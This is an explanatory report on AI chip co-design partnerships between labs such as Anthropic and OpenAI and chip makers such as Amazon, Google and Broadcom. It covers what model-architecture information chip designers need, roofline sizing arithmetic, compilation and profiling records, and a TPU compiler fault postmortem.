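# What custom AI chip partnerships reveal about frontier model architectures

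## How AI labs and chip makers design accelerators together

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for matrix arithmetic, which means multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. Training and running an AI model consists mostly of this arithmetic. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Google has the tensor processing unit (TPU), and Amazon has Trainium. Until a few years ago, most AI labs bought or rented available chips and wrote software to suit them. The largest labs now also help design the chips. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, advises Amazon on future versions of Trainium. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has designed an accelerator called Jalapeño with the chip company Broadcom.

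Designing a chip together with the models that will run on it is usually called co-design. The chip's designers tell the lab which operations the hardware will perform efficiently, and the lab tells them what its models require. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes the structure of its leading models, so co-design can give an outside company information that the lab otherwise keeps private. How much that company learns depends on what a chip designer needs to know.

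### What the chip has to do

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the chip multiplies a list of numbers by the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The chip also has to fetch those weights from memory, and either the fetching or the arithmetic can limit its speed.

When a user sends a prompt, the chip first processes the prompt's tokens together, a phase called prefill. It can fetch a weight once and apply it to thousands of tokens, so prefill speed depends mainly on how fast the chip does arithmetic. In the next phase, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. The chip must fetch weights again for every new token, along with the KV cache (the stored results for earlier tokens), so decode speed depends mainly on memory. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) describes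 a product Amazon built around this difference. Trainium3SR, announced on December 1, 2026, uses an ordinary Trainium3 chip for prefill and a second chip for decode. The second chip keeps its data in SRAM, a fast memory on the chip itself. Ergo, one of Amazon's language models, writes 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 on the two chips together.

Ergo is a useful example because Amazon released it with open weights, so anyone can download it and its structure is public. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) gives its size as 1.1 trillion parameters (roughly, weights), of which 55 billion are active for any one token. Only some are active because Ergo is a mixture of experts, a model in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, called "experts". In Ergo, each token goes to 8 of 256 experts, plus one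 that every token shares.

If each weight takes up one byte, the hardware must fetch about 55 gigabytes to generate one token for one user. That is 22 terabytes a second at 400 tokens a second, and 121 terabytes a second at 2,200. The true figures may well be lower, since smaller number formats and drafting several tokens at once both reduce the traffic. A model of the same total size without experts would need twenty times as much traffic per token, so a designer who doesn't know whether the lab's next models will use experts, or how many weights will be active, has to guess how much memory bandwidth to pay for.

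### What co-design gains

A chip has limited area and power. The maker of a standard chip has to divide both among arithmetic, memory and network links in a way that suits many customers. A lab that knows how much computation, memory traffic and communication its own models need can ask for a different division. OpenAI (2026) describes Jalapeño as a "blank-slate design" for inference (running trained models). Its designers balanced compute, memory and networking so that the chip would work close to its theoretical peak.

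The evidence that designing accelerators together improves them is encouraging but weak. OpenAI said in June 2026 that early tests showed much better performance per watt than the best existing chips, but it gave no number. In August, Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* reported gains in efficiency and throughput over Blackwell, a recent generation of Nvidia GPU. Trainium3 delivers more performance per dollar than Nvidia's GB300 system on the InferenceX benchmark, according to Xie and colleagues. None of these comparisons shows how much the lab's knowledge contributed. Xie and colleagues also point to the "huge markups" that Amazon's competitors charge for chips, and a company that makes its own accelerator avoids the markup whether or not the design is tuned to a particular model.

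Chip design can also influence model design. Most open models since 2023 use SwiGLU inside their experts. Ergo uses a simpler function, which sets negative numbers to zero and squares the rest. This saves one multiplication by a table of weights, and Xie and colleagues judge that it mostly benefits system performance. Amazon designed Ergo jointly with the Trainium3SR chip, according to 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026), a Chinese report from Amazon's cloud conference. Amazon plausibly chose the simpler function to suit the hardware, though it could have had other reasons.

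### Four kinds of knowledge

A lab could pass four different things to a hardware partner. One is the model architecture, which covers the model's layers, their sizes, its experts, how they connect, and its form of attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. Ergo's architecture, for example, includes its expert counts and its use of three layers that attend only to recent tokens for every layer that attends to the whole text. That ratio directly affects how much KV cache the chip must hold.

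A chip designer needs to know how many weights a model has and what format they are in, but hardly ever their values, since multiplying by 0.3 takes as long as multiplying by 0.7. The training recipe consists of the data, objectives, schedules and methods that produce the weights. Some parts of it affect the design of a training chip, such as the precision of the arithmetic and the way a lab splits a training run across machines, but the choice of training data mostly does not.

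A lab that wants a chip to fit its models also has to tell the chip maker something about models it has not yet built, because chips take time to develop. OpenAI and Broadcom took nine months to get Jalapeño from initial design to tape-out, when a finished design is sent for manufacture, and they believe this is the fastest any advanced chip of this kind has been developed. OpenAI had samples running in its lab by June 2026 and planned first deployment for the end of the year. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* reported that large volumes would come in 2027. Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, reports that Amazon announced Trainium4 in December 2025 and expects its first large Trainium4 systems in the second half of 2027, when the models of 2025 will be old.

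AI may shorten the wait for a new chip. OpenAI used its own models to speed up parts of Jalapeño's design. Amazon used AI agents to run hundreds of power-saving experiments in parallel, and 智东西 reports that the agents did months of circuit work in under a week. Faster design would let a lab disclose its plans later, when it is more certain of them.

The following discussion covers model architecture, which is the knowledge chip designers need most. Architecture here includes forecasts of a future model's size and shape, although these are less certain than details of existing models.

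### The main arrangements

Trainium, developed by Amazon's chip-design group Annapurna Labs, is the leading example of a cloud provider's chip that an outside lab helps to shape. When Amazon announced a larger deal with Anthropic in April 2026, it said that the two engineering teams communicate almost daily, on everything from low-level optimization to "high-level architectural decisions for next-generation chips". Anthropic also gives Annapurna feedback from Claude's training workloads. Amazon has a commercial interest in making the relationship sound close, and Anthropic's own announcement discussed chip design only in a quote from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Still, Amazon's public claim is specific and names the customer, and there is no obvious reason to doubt its substance.

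Project Rainier, a computing cluster that Amazon built with Anthropic, has nearly half a million Trainium2 chips, and by April 2026 Anthropic was using over a million Trainium2 chips in total. Amazon said that Anthropic's feedback also improves the chips for other Amazon cloud customers, and Xie and colleagues report that Amazon will start selling Trainium3 outside its own cloud in 2027. Anthropic's competitors may therefore end up running their models on chips with features that Annapurna added with Claude in mind.

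Anthropic also trains and runs Claude on Google's TPUs, but from the public record this appears more like a purchase than a design partnership. Anthropic (2026) announced in April that it had signed up for several gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027, and mentioned no joint work on the chip. Google may well listen to such a large customer about future TPUs, but the announcement gives no evidence of it.

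OpenAI took on more of the work for its Jalapeño chip, doing the core design itself based on its plans for future models. It hired Broadcom to turn that architecture into a design that a factory can make. Celestica, an electronics manufacturer, supplies expertise in boards, racks and whole systems. This arrangement keeps the most sensitive conversations inside OpenAI, between its researchers and its hardware team, although Broadcom says the two companies are developing the chip together. OpenAI still depends on Nvidia, especially for training new models. Anthropic also has its own chip team.

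A lab can also ask the maker of a general-purpose chip to tune it. Anthropic (2025) announced such an agreement with Nvidia on November 18, 2025. The companies would work together on design and engineering, and their stated goals were to optimize Claude for Nvidia's hardware and to optimize "future NVIDIA architectures for Anthropic workloads". ("Architecture" here means chip design.) In the announcement, the companies named no chip feature that Nvidia would add. Nvidia sells to nearly every AI developer, so it has less reason than Annapurna to tailor a design to one lab. AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs, made a similar agreement with OpenAI in October 2025. It covers 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs over several generations, and the companies said they would share technical expertise to improve their product plans.

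### Who does what

Several groups work on an accelerator in turn, and each needs different information. The architects first decide how many arithmetic units and how much memory the chip will have, which number formats it will support and how it will connect to neighboring chips. Of all the design decisions, these depend most on the model. OpenAI makes them for Jalapeño, Annapurna for Trainium and Google for the TPU.

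Physical design comes next: engineers turn the architecture into an exact layout of circuits and wires that meets its targets for speed and power. Broadcom does this for OpenAI and contributes its networking technology. It also has a large part in Google's chips, and Tom's Hardware reported in April 2026 that it had committed to designing and supplying future generations of TPUs through 2031. Physical designers work from a description of the chip, so in principle they need to know much less about the model than architects do. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, then manufactures the layout. OpenAI's announcement does not name the foundry for Jalapeño. Other firms mount the chips on boards and install them in racks, which requires knowledge of power, cooling and cabling.

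A chip also needs software, including a compiler, which turns a model's description into instructions, and kernels, which are small programs that each carry out one operation efficiently on that chip. OpenAI writes kernels for Jalapeño itself. For Trainium, Amazon supplies the compiler and a language for writing kernels, called NKI, while SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic runs its own inference engine and writes all its own kernels. Anthropic can therefore keep the code that most closely mirrors Claude's structure to itself, at least until it needs Amazon's help to fix a problem.

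### The scale of the deals

Companies measure these deals in gigawatts as well as dollars because electrical power limits how many chips a data center can run. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The dollar figures in the table are minimums from the amended IPO prospectus that Anthropic filed on November 2, 2026, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

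| Lab and partner | Chips | Size | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Amazon | Trainium2 to Trainium4, with an option on later ones | Up to 5 GW; at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Anthropic and Google | TPUs, through Google's cloud | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Anthropic and Broadcom | TPUs | About 3.5 GW | From 2027 |
| Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia | Nvidia Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin | Up to 1 GW at first; at least $44.9 billion, owed to Microsoft | November 2026 to June 2033 |
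| OpenAI and Broadcom | Jalapeño and its successors | Aim of 10 GW | By 2029 |

Anthropic must pay its three cloud minimums, which total $276.2 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. That is about 31% of the $895.4 billion of computing and infrastructure it has signed for. It expects to spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on TPU computing between 2028 and 2031. Broadcom will also finance the chips Anthropic leases from it by accepting up to $42 billion in interest-bearing notes instead of cash, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic blacked out the prices per unit of hardware in the published contracts.

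Large spending commitments give a lab more to gain from talking to chip designers. Anthropic must pay Amazon until 2036, and by then Amazon will probably be selling generations of Trainium that nobody has designed yet. If those chips are a poor fit for Claude, Anthropic bears much of the cost.

### Partners that build competing models

Several of these partners sell models of their own. Google has Gemini, and Nvidia publishes open-weight models. TechRepublic's *AWS re:Invent Day 2* reported that Amazon added some of Nvidia's models to its model-rental service in December 2025, alongside its own Nova 2 models. Ergo now brings Amazon closer to the frontier. Amazon (2026) reported that Ergo scored 74.2 on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 71.3. On private software tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which Amazon considers the fairest test, Ergo scored 65.4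 and Opus 5.5 scored 85.3.

The same companies also invest in the labs. Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic before April 2026, when it added $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more. It has also agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, most of it subject to conditions. In the November 2025 agreement, Nvidia committed up to $10 billion to Anthropic and Microsoft committed up to $5 billion. Microsoft also has contractual rights to OpenAI's chip work. These stakes give a partner a reason to want the lab to do well, even while the two compete for sales. They do not necessarily bring control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of the company's non-voting shares as mainly "strategic business partners".

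Anthropic has warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft may "gain insight" into its business and its computing needs that "could inform their competitive strategies" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A prospectus lists possible risks, so the warning is not evidence that any supplier has used what it learned. The warning mentions computing needs but not model architecture, though the two are hard to separate when the supplier is designing the chip. Broadcom is a safer partner in that it does not sell a rival to Claude or ChatGPT, but it simultaneously works on Google's TPUs, supplies them to Anthropic and implements OpenAI's Jalapeño.

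## What a chip team is told before the chip exists

A chip team has to ask about a lab's models long before it has a chip to run them on. *Exciting Directions for ML Models and the Implications for Computing Hardware* (Dean and Vahdat, 2023) puts the usual time from idea to production at about three years. Dean and Vahdat, both senior engineers at Google, described judging new chip designs by their expected performance for the money three to five years later. At first the team needs only rough figures for size and speed, but by the end it wants real programs to run.

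### Requirements

A project starts with targets for speed, power and cost. According to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), OpenAI judged its Jalapeño chip by how long a user waits for the last token of an answer and how many tokens the system produces per joule. Such targets reveal something about a lab's business but very little about its models.

The lab reveals more when it describes the workload behind the targets. OpenAI says its "roadmap of models, kernels, serving systems, and product needs" informed Jalapeño. It hasn't published the details, but the chip's architects would presumably learn the models' sizes and shapes from the roadmap, and learn from the serving systems how many users share a chip and how long their conversations are.

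Google has been more open about which facts it used. Vahdat says in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that Google sized the on-chip memory of TPU 8i, its 2026 inference chip, for the KV cache of reasoning models in production. It based the network bandwidth of TPU 8t, its training chip, on how training a trillion-parameter model is split among chips. DeepMind, Google's AI lab, helped design both chips, so the facts about Gemini could stay inside Google. When Annapurna designs a chip with Claude in mind, Anthropic has to send the equivalent facts to a supplier.

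### The sizing formulas

A few lines of arithmetic connect a model's dimensions to a first specification for the chip. Suppose one step of work needs F operations and moves D bytes between memory and the arithmetic units. The chip can perform P operations a second and move W bytes a second. Even if it does both at once, the step takes at least as long as the slower of the two:

time ≥ the larger of F ÷ P and D ÷ W

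Engineers call this the roofline model. Now take one decode step, in which the chip generates one token for each of B users. Pope, Douglas and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference*, count two operations per weight for each token, a multiplication and an addition. For a model with N weights, all of them active:

F = 2 × N × B

This leaves out attention's own arithmetic, which is usually small in a large model but grows with the length of the text. The chip reads each weight once per step, however many users share it, and it also reads every user's KV cache. If a weight takes up w bytes, each user has a context of L tokens, and the cache takes up k bytes per token, then:

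D = w × N + k × L × B

The value of k depends on the model's attention. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) gives the standard formula, which multiplies the number of layers, the number of attention heads that store results, the size of each head and the bytes per number, then doubles the result because each head stores two lists. Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, 8 storing heads of size 128 and two bytes per number. Its cache therefore takes 327,680 bytes per token, about a third of a megabyte.

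Jalapeño can perform 13.4 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second. It has 216 GiB of memory (232 gigabytes), which it reads at 15.4 terabytes a second. The table shows the formulas' results for Llama-3-70B on a single Jalapeño, assuming 4-bit weights.

| Users | Context (tokens) | Weights read | KV cache read | Shortest possible step | Tokens per second, all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 35 GB | 2.6 GB | 2.4 ms | 410 |
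| 32 | 8,000 | 35 GB | 84 GB | 7.7 ms | 4,100 |
| 4 | 128,000 | 35 GB | 168 GB | 13.2 ms | 300 |

In every row, the arithmetic would take less than half a millisecond at peak speed, so memory limits the speed. Real systems are slower than these limits. ServeTheHome reports that memory bandwidth alone would let 128 Jalapeños generate 1,000 to 2,000 tokens a second for each user, and that OpenAI acknowledges the real system falls well short. Delays between chips are one reason. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of the limits on decode speed, adds those delays and memory capacity to the two terms above.

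### How each property of the model sets a specification

Model size determines how much memory the chips need and how much weight data they read at each step. Context length can matter just as much. At 128,000 tokens, each Llama user needs 42 gigabytes of cache, and the chip has room for only four such caches beside the weights. Users served at the same time share each read of the weights, but the chip has to read each user's cache separately. *Inference-Time Hyper-Scaling with KV Cache Compression* (2025) points out that cache reads are the only memory traffic that grows with both the number of users and the length of their texts.

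A forecast of context length is of little use to a chip designer who doesn't know the type of attention. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, stores a compressed cache of 1,152 bytes per token in each layer, while Llama-3-70B stores 4,096. Without compression or sharing between heads, DeepSeek-V3 would need 65,536. A designer who knew only the planned context length could misjudge the cache size by a factor of more than fifty.

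The number format sets w and also affects P, because the chip needs circuits for each format it supports at full speed. In the example, 8-bit weights would double the weight traffic to 70 gigabytes. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, say that 4-bit arithmetic doubles the throughput of TPU 8t's matrix unit. Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026) describes an inference chip, MTIA 450, that is six times faster at 4-bit arithmetic than at 16-bit. The 4-bit circuits are mostly wasted if a lab's models lose too much quality at that precision, so the lab has to tell the designers what precision it expects to use.

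The number of experts has a less obvious effect. Ergo uses only a small part of its weights for any one token, but different users' tokens go to different experts. With 8 of 256 experts per token, and if the choices are even and independent, the share of experts that a batch of B users needs is:

1 − (1 − 8 ÷ 256)^B

This comes to 3% for one user, 64% for 32 users and 98% for 128. A busy chip reads nearly the whole model at every step but does only a twentieth of the arithmetic that a model without experts would require. Ignoring the KV cache, a Jalapeño system would need about 218 users to keep its arithmetic units as busy as its memory on a model without experts, and about 4,350 on Ergo. A lab that expects to use many small experts should therefore ask for more memory bandwidth and less arithmetic than one that doesn't.

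Current chips differ a lot in this balance:

| Chip | Main use | 4-bit operations per second | Memory bandwidth | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU 8t | Training | 12.6 quadrillion | 6.5 TB/s | 1,930 |
| TPU 8i | Inference | 10.1 quadrillion | 8.6 TB/s | 1,174 |
| Jalapeño | Inference | 13.4 quadrillion | 15.4 TB/s | 870 |

Large models also need a network between chips. In the simplest layout that Pope and colleagues describe, every chip holds a slice of each layer, and the chips exchange results after each layer. The amount of data exchanged depends on the number of users and on the model's width, the length of the list of numbers it keeps for each token. Adding chips reduces the time for arithmetic and memory, but not for this exchange. Experts create more traffic because a token may have to travel to the chip that holds the expert it needs. For TPU 8i, Google replaced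 its usual grid-like network, in which a message could need 16 hops to cross 1,024 chips, with one that needs at most seven.

### Performance modelling

The formulas narrow the choices, and then engineers test candidate designs in simulators. *AccelForge* (Andrulis, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) describes an academic simulator that models devices, circuits, chip architecture and workload together. It also searches for a good mapping, meaning a way to divide the work over the hardware. Dean and Vahdat cite a study with about 10^13 hardware options, and about 10^2300 combinations once the mappings are included.

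The best public account of this stage at a large chip maker is from Google. *Coco* (Kushnir, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI assistant that TPU architects use every day. The assistant works from a database of simulation results, chip specifications and model hyperparameters, the numbers that define a model's structure. So at this stage the architecture is in a form that engineers can search and copy.

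A lab could try to avoid this by doing the calculations itself and giving its partner only the results, such as 15 terabytes a second and 870 operations per byte. But one of Google's findings suggests that the partner could then miss useful design changes. Kushnir and colleagues report that tripling on-chip memory from 128 to 384 megabytes helps mixture-of-experts models with fewer than 64 experts when the answer has to arrive in under two seconds. Under those conditions, the chip can hold expert weights close to the arithmetic units and fetch them before they are needed. The benefit disappears with more experts or a looser time limit. The simple formulas would not have predicted this, and chip architects would struggle to find it without a fairly exact description of the model.

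The lab also has to repeat the disclosure. Google refreshes its chip specifications and model assumptions every quarter, and Kushnir and colleagues say that a new chip's projected advantage can then shift by tens of percent. The architects have to work out how much of the shift is due to the chip, the models or the way the work is divided. A partner working from a year-old description could easily optimize for a model the lab has abandoned.

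### From chip architecture to tape-out

Chip architects need a list of operation sizes when they fix the design of the arithmetic units. Most accelerators multiply matrices on a grid of fixed dimensions. If the grid is 256 numbers wide and a model's matrix is 320 wide, the chip needs two passes and wastes 37.5% of its capacity. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) says that TPUs and Trainium have very large grids and can need large batches, or dimensions that are exact multiples of the grid size, to run efficiently. The Jalapeño chip also handles smaller shapes well, so it is less sensitive to any one model's dimensions. A lab whose partner uses large grids has more reason to disclose exact sizes, or to choose sizes that suit the grid.

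The architects also have to decide how to connect the chips. Jalapeño has a fast network that runs at 600 gigabytes a second within groups of 128 chips, and a slower one that runs at 200 gigabytes a second across 2,048 chips. ServeTheHome reports that OpenAI intends to use the faster network to split individual layers across chips and the slower one to distribute experts. To set those speeds sensibly, the designers needed at least an estimate of how much traffic each use would create.

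Engineers next describe the circuits in code, known as RTL, and test whether the code behaves correctly. At this point they mostly need to know about the chip, but the workload still affects power. In an example from Dean and Vahdat, a job limited by arithmetic draws 800 amperes and one limited by memory draws 600. The people who lay out the power wiring need to know about such peaks, but not how many experts the model has.

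The requirements can keep changing while engineers write the code. OpenAI's engineers told the Hot Chips conference that they started without a complete specification. They repeatedly simulated workloads, measured the circuits and revised the design, and they made major changes up to the day they froze the code. According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI's simulator predicts Jalapeño's measured performance to within 5%, so OpenAI can estimate how well a new model would run on the chip without having the hardware.

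By tape-out, Dean and Vahdat want software already running on an emulator, a machine that imitates the unfinished chip. The team now needs sample programs, either real kernels or stand-ins, and not just numbers in a spreadsheet. Real kernels reveal much more about a model than stand-ins do, as does later debugging. After tape-out, changing the circuits requires another round of manufacturing. OpenAI has already ordered one for Jalapeño, and Shan and colleagues report that the revised chip will deliver about 25% more performance per watt.

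### Forecasting the models

Google's early experience shows how quickly a workload can go out of date. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017) applied the roofline model to six applications on the first TPU. Memory bandwidth limited four of them, which used older types of neural network, and arithmetic limited the other two, which processed images. None of the six used a transformer, the type of model that Google researchers introduced later that year and that underlies ChatGPT and Claude. Google (2020) presented its training chips at Hot Chips and listed high performance on new workloads "out-of-the-box" among its goals.

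Some forecasts about models are broad enough to publish. In a 2023 talk, Dean and Vahdat told chip architects that models were moving toward mixture-of-experts designs, which would increase the demands on memory capacity and on routing data between chips. Google's 2026 chips are consistent with that forecast. The talk also said that experts might differ in size and that models might gain new parts over time. Designers would have needed much more private information to decide whether to devote chip area to supporting either.

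Extrapolating from older models can't easily replace this information. Norm Jouppi, a leading TPU designer, put model growth at tenfold a year in slides from a 2025 talk, hosted online by Brookhaven National Laboratory. At that rate, a designer who expected fivefold growth a year would be too low by a factor of eight after three years. Meta has access to its own model developers, but it says that workloads may still have changed substantially by the time a chip reaches production, often two years after the workload projections. It therefore builds chips from reusable parts so that it can release a new one roughly every six months.

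OpenAI chose flexibility by putting prefill and decode on the same chip, because the balance between them keeps changing. Amazon and Google now use separate chips for different kinds of work. OpenAI also built a larger network than current models need. Shan and colleagues estimate that this network makes up only about 10% of the system's cost, and say that it leaves room for models of 10 to 20 trillion parameters or contexts of 2 to 4 million tokens. Spare capacity like this lets a lab give its partner a range and keep the exact plan private, though the top of the range still hints at the lab's ambitions.

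The results so far suggest that a range can be enough. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell systems at peak throughput on three open models. OpenAI designed none of the three for the chip. According to Shan and colleagues, it hadn't written kernels for DeepSeek's type of attention until it ran the benchmark. They conclude that Jalapeño is a general inference chip and that press reports of a chip specialized for OpenAI's models are wrong. The comparison somewhat favors Jalapeño because it has newer memory than Blackwell. OpenAI says the advantage was even larger on its own frontier models. It attributes this to their size, but a closer fit between chip and model could have contributed.

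### Whether faster design reduces the need for forecasts

The nine months that OpenAI gives for Jalapeño's development cover only part of the project. ServeTheHome reports that they run from the first circuit code to tape-out, and that OpenAI had an architecture concept in late 2024. Shan and colleagues date the start of work to the middle of 2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team, and tape-out to November 2025, about 16 months later. Tom's Hardware says a custom chip usually takes 18 months to two years to design from scratch, so by this count Jalapeño was only modestly faster than usual. AI may not have been the only reason, since Broadcom also saves time by reusing circuits across its customers' chips.

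Tape-out also comes well before a chip is useful. Jalapeño's first deployment is planned for 13 months after tape-out, and Shan and colleagues expect most of the production at the end of 2027. Even if OpenAI had designed Jalapeño overnight in November 2025, it would have needed to forecast its models two years ahead for most of the chips. OpenAI will also want to use the chips for years. If they last six years, as one of Dean and Vahdat's calculations assumes for a server, some will still be running in 2033.

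AI may help more by making finished chips easier to program. OpenAI used its own coding models to get the three open models running fast on Jalapeño within two months. If that becomes normal, a chip team will have less need to know a future model's exact operations, because engineers can write efficient kernels for them later. But software can't add memory or bandwidth to a finished chip, so the team will still need forecasts of model size, context length and the proportion of weights in use.

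Faster design also requires a lab to discuss its plans more often. By August 2026, before any Jalapeño had entered service, OpenAI was well into developing the second generation and had started to shape the third. A lab on Meta's six-month schedule would update its partner even more often, and its later, more certain forecasts would describe models much closer to release.

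## What programming and debugging the chip exposes

Once a chip exists, the lab has to turn its models into programs that run on it. Those programs describe a model far more exactly than the forecasts used to design the chip. However, the lab's engineers do most of this work on machines the lab controls, so the chip maker normally sees the details only when the lab sends them, usually because something has broken or runs too slowly.

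### From source code to running chip

Researchers usually write a model in Python, with a framework such as PyTorch or JAX. The framework turns their code into a computation graph, which lists the model's operations and how data flows between them. Frameworks can pass this graph to a compiler using StableHLO, a standard set of operations that the OpenXLA project maintains. The graph gives the dimensions and number format of each operation's inputs. In Llama-3-70B's graph, for example, each of the 80 layers includes multiplications by tables of 8,192 by 28,672 numbers. An engineer who has the graph can read the complete architecture from it instead of having to infer it.

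The compiler can generate the kernels, or the lab can write them by hand for the most important operations. Kernel code often works for many sizes, so it may reveal little about how big the model is. It does show which operations the model performs, so a lab that had invented a new form of attention might care more about hiding the kernel for it than the model's layer count.

The compiler combines the graph and the kernels into a program of machine instructions. On Trainium, the compiler is neuronx-cc and the finished file is a NEFF, according to *AWS Custom Silicon for AI*, an online guide. In this file, the model's dimensions have become loop counts and memory addresses. They are harder to read there than in the graph, but someone who had the file and knew the chip well could probably work out most of them.

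When the program runs, a profiler can record what each part of the chip does and for how long. Ron Diamant, Trainium's chief architect, demonstrated Amazon's profiler, Neuron Explorer, in a December 2025 talk (machine-made transcript in Kazuya, *AWS re:Invent 2025*). An engineer can start from a named operation, such as self-attention, and click down to single instructions with timings in nanoseconds. The tool also links each line of source code to the instructions it produced. Trainium multiplies matrices in tiles of 128 by 128 numbers, and the record of one tile looks much the same for any model. But an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix takes 4,096 tiles, so a full trace contains the sizes of the model's matrices.

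Some crash reports give only an error code, but when a program doesn't fit in memory, XLA's error message can list the largest blocks of data, with their dimensions and the operations that created them. Engineers can also have XLA save the whole graph, then attach it to a bug report.

The data center's owner collects telemetry on power, temperature, hardware errors and network traffic. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, says it recently added live power monitoring for each die (a single piece of silicon) to the Trainium driver. Power use gives only a rough clue about the model. In Dean and Vahdat's example, it would help show whether arithmetic or memory limits a job's speed.

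| Record | What it contains about the architecture | Who normally has it |
|---|---|---|
| Computation graph | Every operation, dimension and connection | The lab |
| Kernels | The method for each operation, sometimes its sizes | Whoever wrote them |
| Compiled program | Most of what is in the graph, in a form that is hard to read | The lab |
| Profiler output | Order, sizes and timing of operations, often with their names | The lab, and vendor engineers who help with tuning |
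| Crash report | Anything from an error code to the whole graph | The lab, and the vendor if the lab reports the fault |
| Fleet telemetry | Number of chips, power and traffic | The data center's owner |

### What a vendor could see

A lab that rents chips typically runs the compiler and profiler inside its own virtual machines, so it can use Amazon's compiler without sending Amazon the graph.

A vendor could see more if it tried, because it writes the driver and the chip's internal software. Amazon and Google also own the data centers. Amazon says that its Nitro hardware isolates customers' workloads, and a cloud company that spied on one of its largest customers would put its whole business at risk. There is no public evidence that Amazon or Google has copied a lab's programs. A vendor is more likely to learn about them when a lab asks for help, and Anthropic has described some of its dealings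 with both companies.

### Anthropic's work on Trainium

In November 2024, Anthropic said it was writing low-level kernels for Trainium, contributing to Neuron (Amazon's software for the chip) and working with Annapurna on future generations of Trainium. AWS listed NKI's low-level access among Anthropic's reasons for choosing the chip. A contribution to Neuron could be anything from a bug fix to a general-purpose kernel, and would not have to contain Claude's dimensions.

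The December 2025 talk gives a better idea of what Anthropic is willing to show. Jonathan Gray, who leads its inference work on Trainium, offered an overview of Anthropic's model architectures, then said he was joking because "we still do have some trade secrets". He instead showed the profiler's record of a real attention kernel, which had three parts: a large multiplication that prepares the inputs, the attention step, and another multiplication that returns the results to the rest of the model.

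Gray then explained how Anthropic's engineers had made the kernel faster. They doubled the speed of the first multiplication by moving from a 16-bit to an 8-bit format. They made attention 13% faster by moving data between memory banks in fewer, larger steps. They also saved time in decode by sending results directly between the fast memories of different chips. After these changes, the kernel kept the matrix unit busy about 60% of the time on Trainium2 and over 90% on Trainium3.

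The audience learned how Anthropic tunes a kernel and that it uses 8-bit arithmetic, but Gray's description would fit almost any current language model. Gray did not say how many layers, attention heads or experts the model has. An Amazon engineer with the complete profile could have seen the kernel's exact sizes, but not the design of the rest of the model.

Some exchanges between the companies probably involve even less. Diamant said that customers had asked for more control over when instructions run and where data sits in memory, and that Amazon had added it. According to Kazuya, Diamant also recalled Amazon showing Anthropic a feature that suggests fixes for bottlenecks. An Anthropic engineer called it the dream of every performance engineer. Neither conversation required Anthropic to describe Claude. Trainium also has an engine that runs ordinary C code, which Gray recommended for any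 "weird operation" in a custom architecture that doesn't suit the chip's other engines. A lab can use it to run a new operation without asking Amazon for support, although a dedicated circuit would usually be faster.

Anthropic now runs Claude for customers on both Trainium2 and Trainium3, Chen and Patel (2026) report in *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*. It also uses both chips for rollouts, in which a model attempts tasks so that the lab can train it on the results. Amazon raised its targets for Trainium4 at re:Invent in December 2026, 智东西 reports. It now aims for ten times Trainium3's computing performance, up from six a year earlier, and five times its memory bandwidth, up from four. With Ergo, Annapurna can also look for faults using a very large in-house model, so it may need Anthropic's help finding them less often.

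### The TPU compiler fault

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) is the most detailed public account of a fault in a lab's use of an outside company's chip, in this case Google's TPU. It describes three separate faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. One sent requests to the wrong servers. Another, a misconfiguration of TPU servers, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was in the TPU version of XLA.

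To choose each token, Claude calculates a probability for every possible token and picks at random among the likeliest. Anthropic splits its models across many chips, so the software has to compare these probabilities over the network. Anthropic saved time with approximate top-k, an operation that finds the likeliest tokens but allows small errors among the unlikely ones.

In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token. Its models calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the XLA compiler converted some of the operations to 32 bits because part of the TPU works natively at that precision. Two steps in the program could then rank different tokens first. Anthropic added a workaround. In late August 2025, it removed the workaround and deployed code meant to fix the precision problem properly. The workaround had been hiding a worse fault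 in approximate top-k, the operation that finds the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results with certain batch sizes and model configurations.

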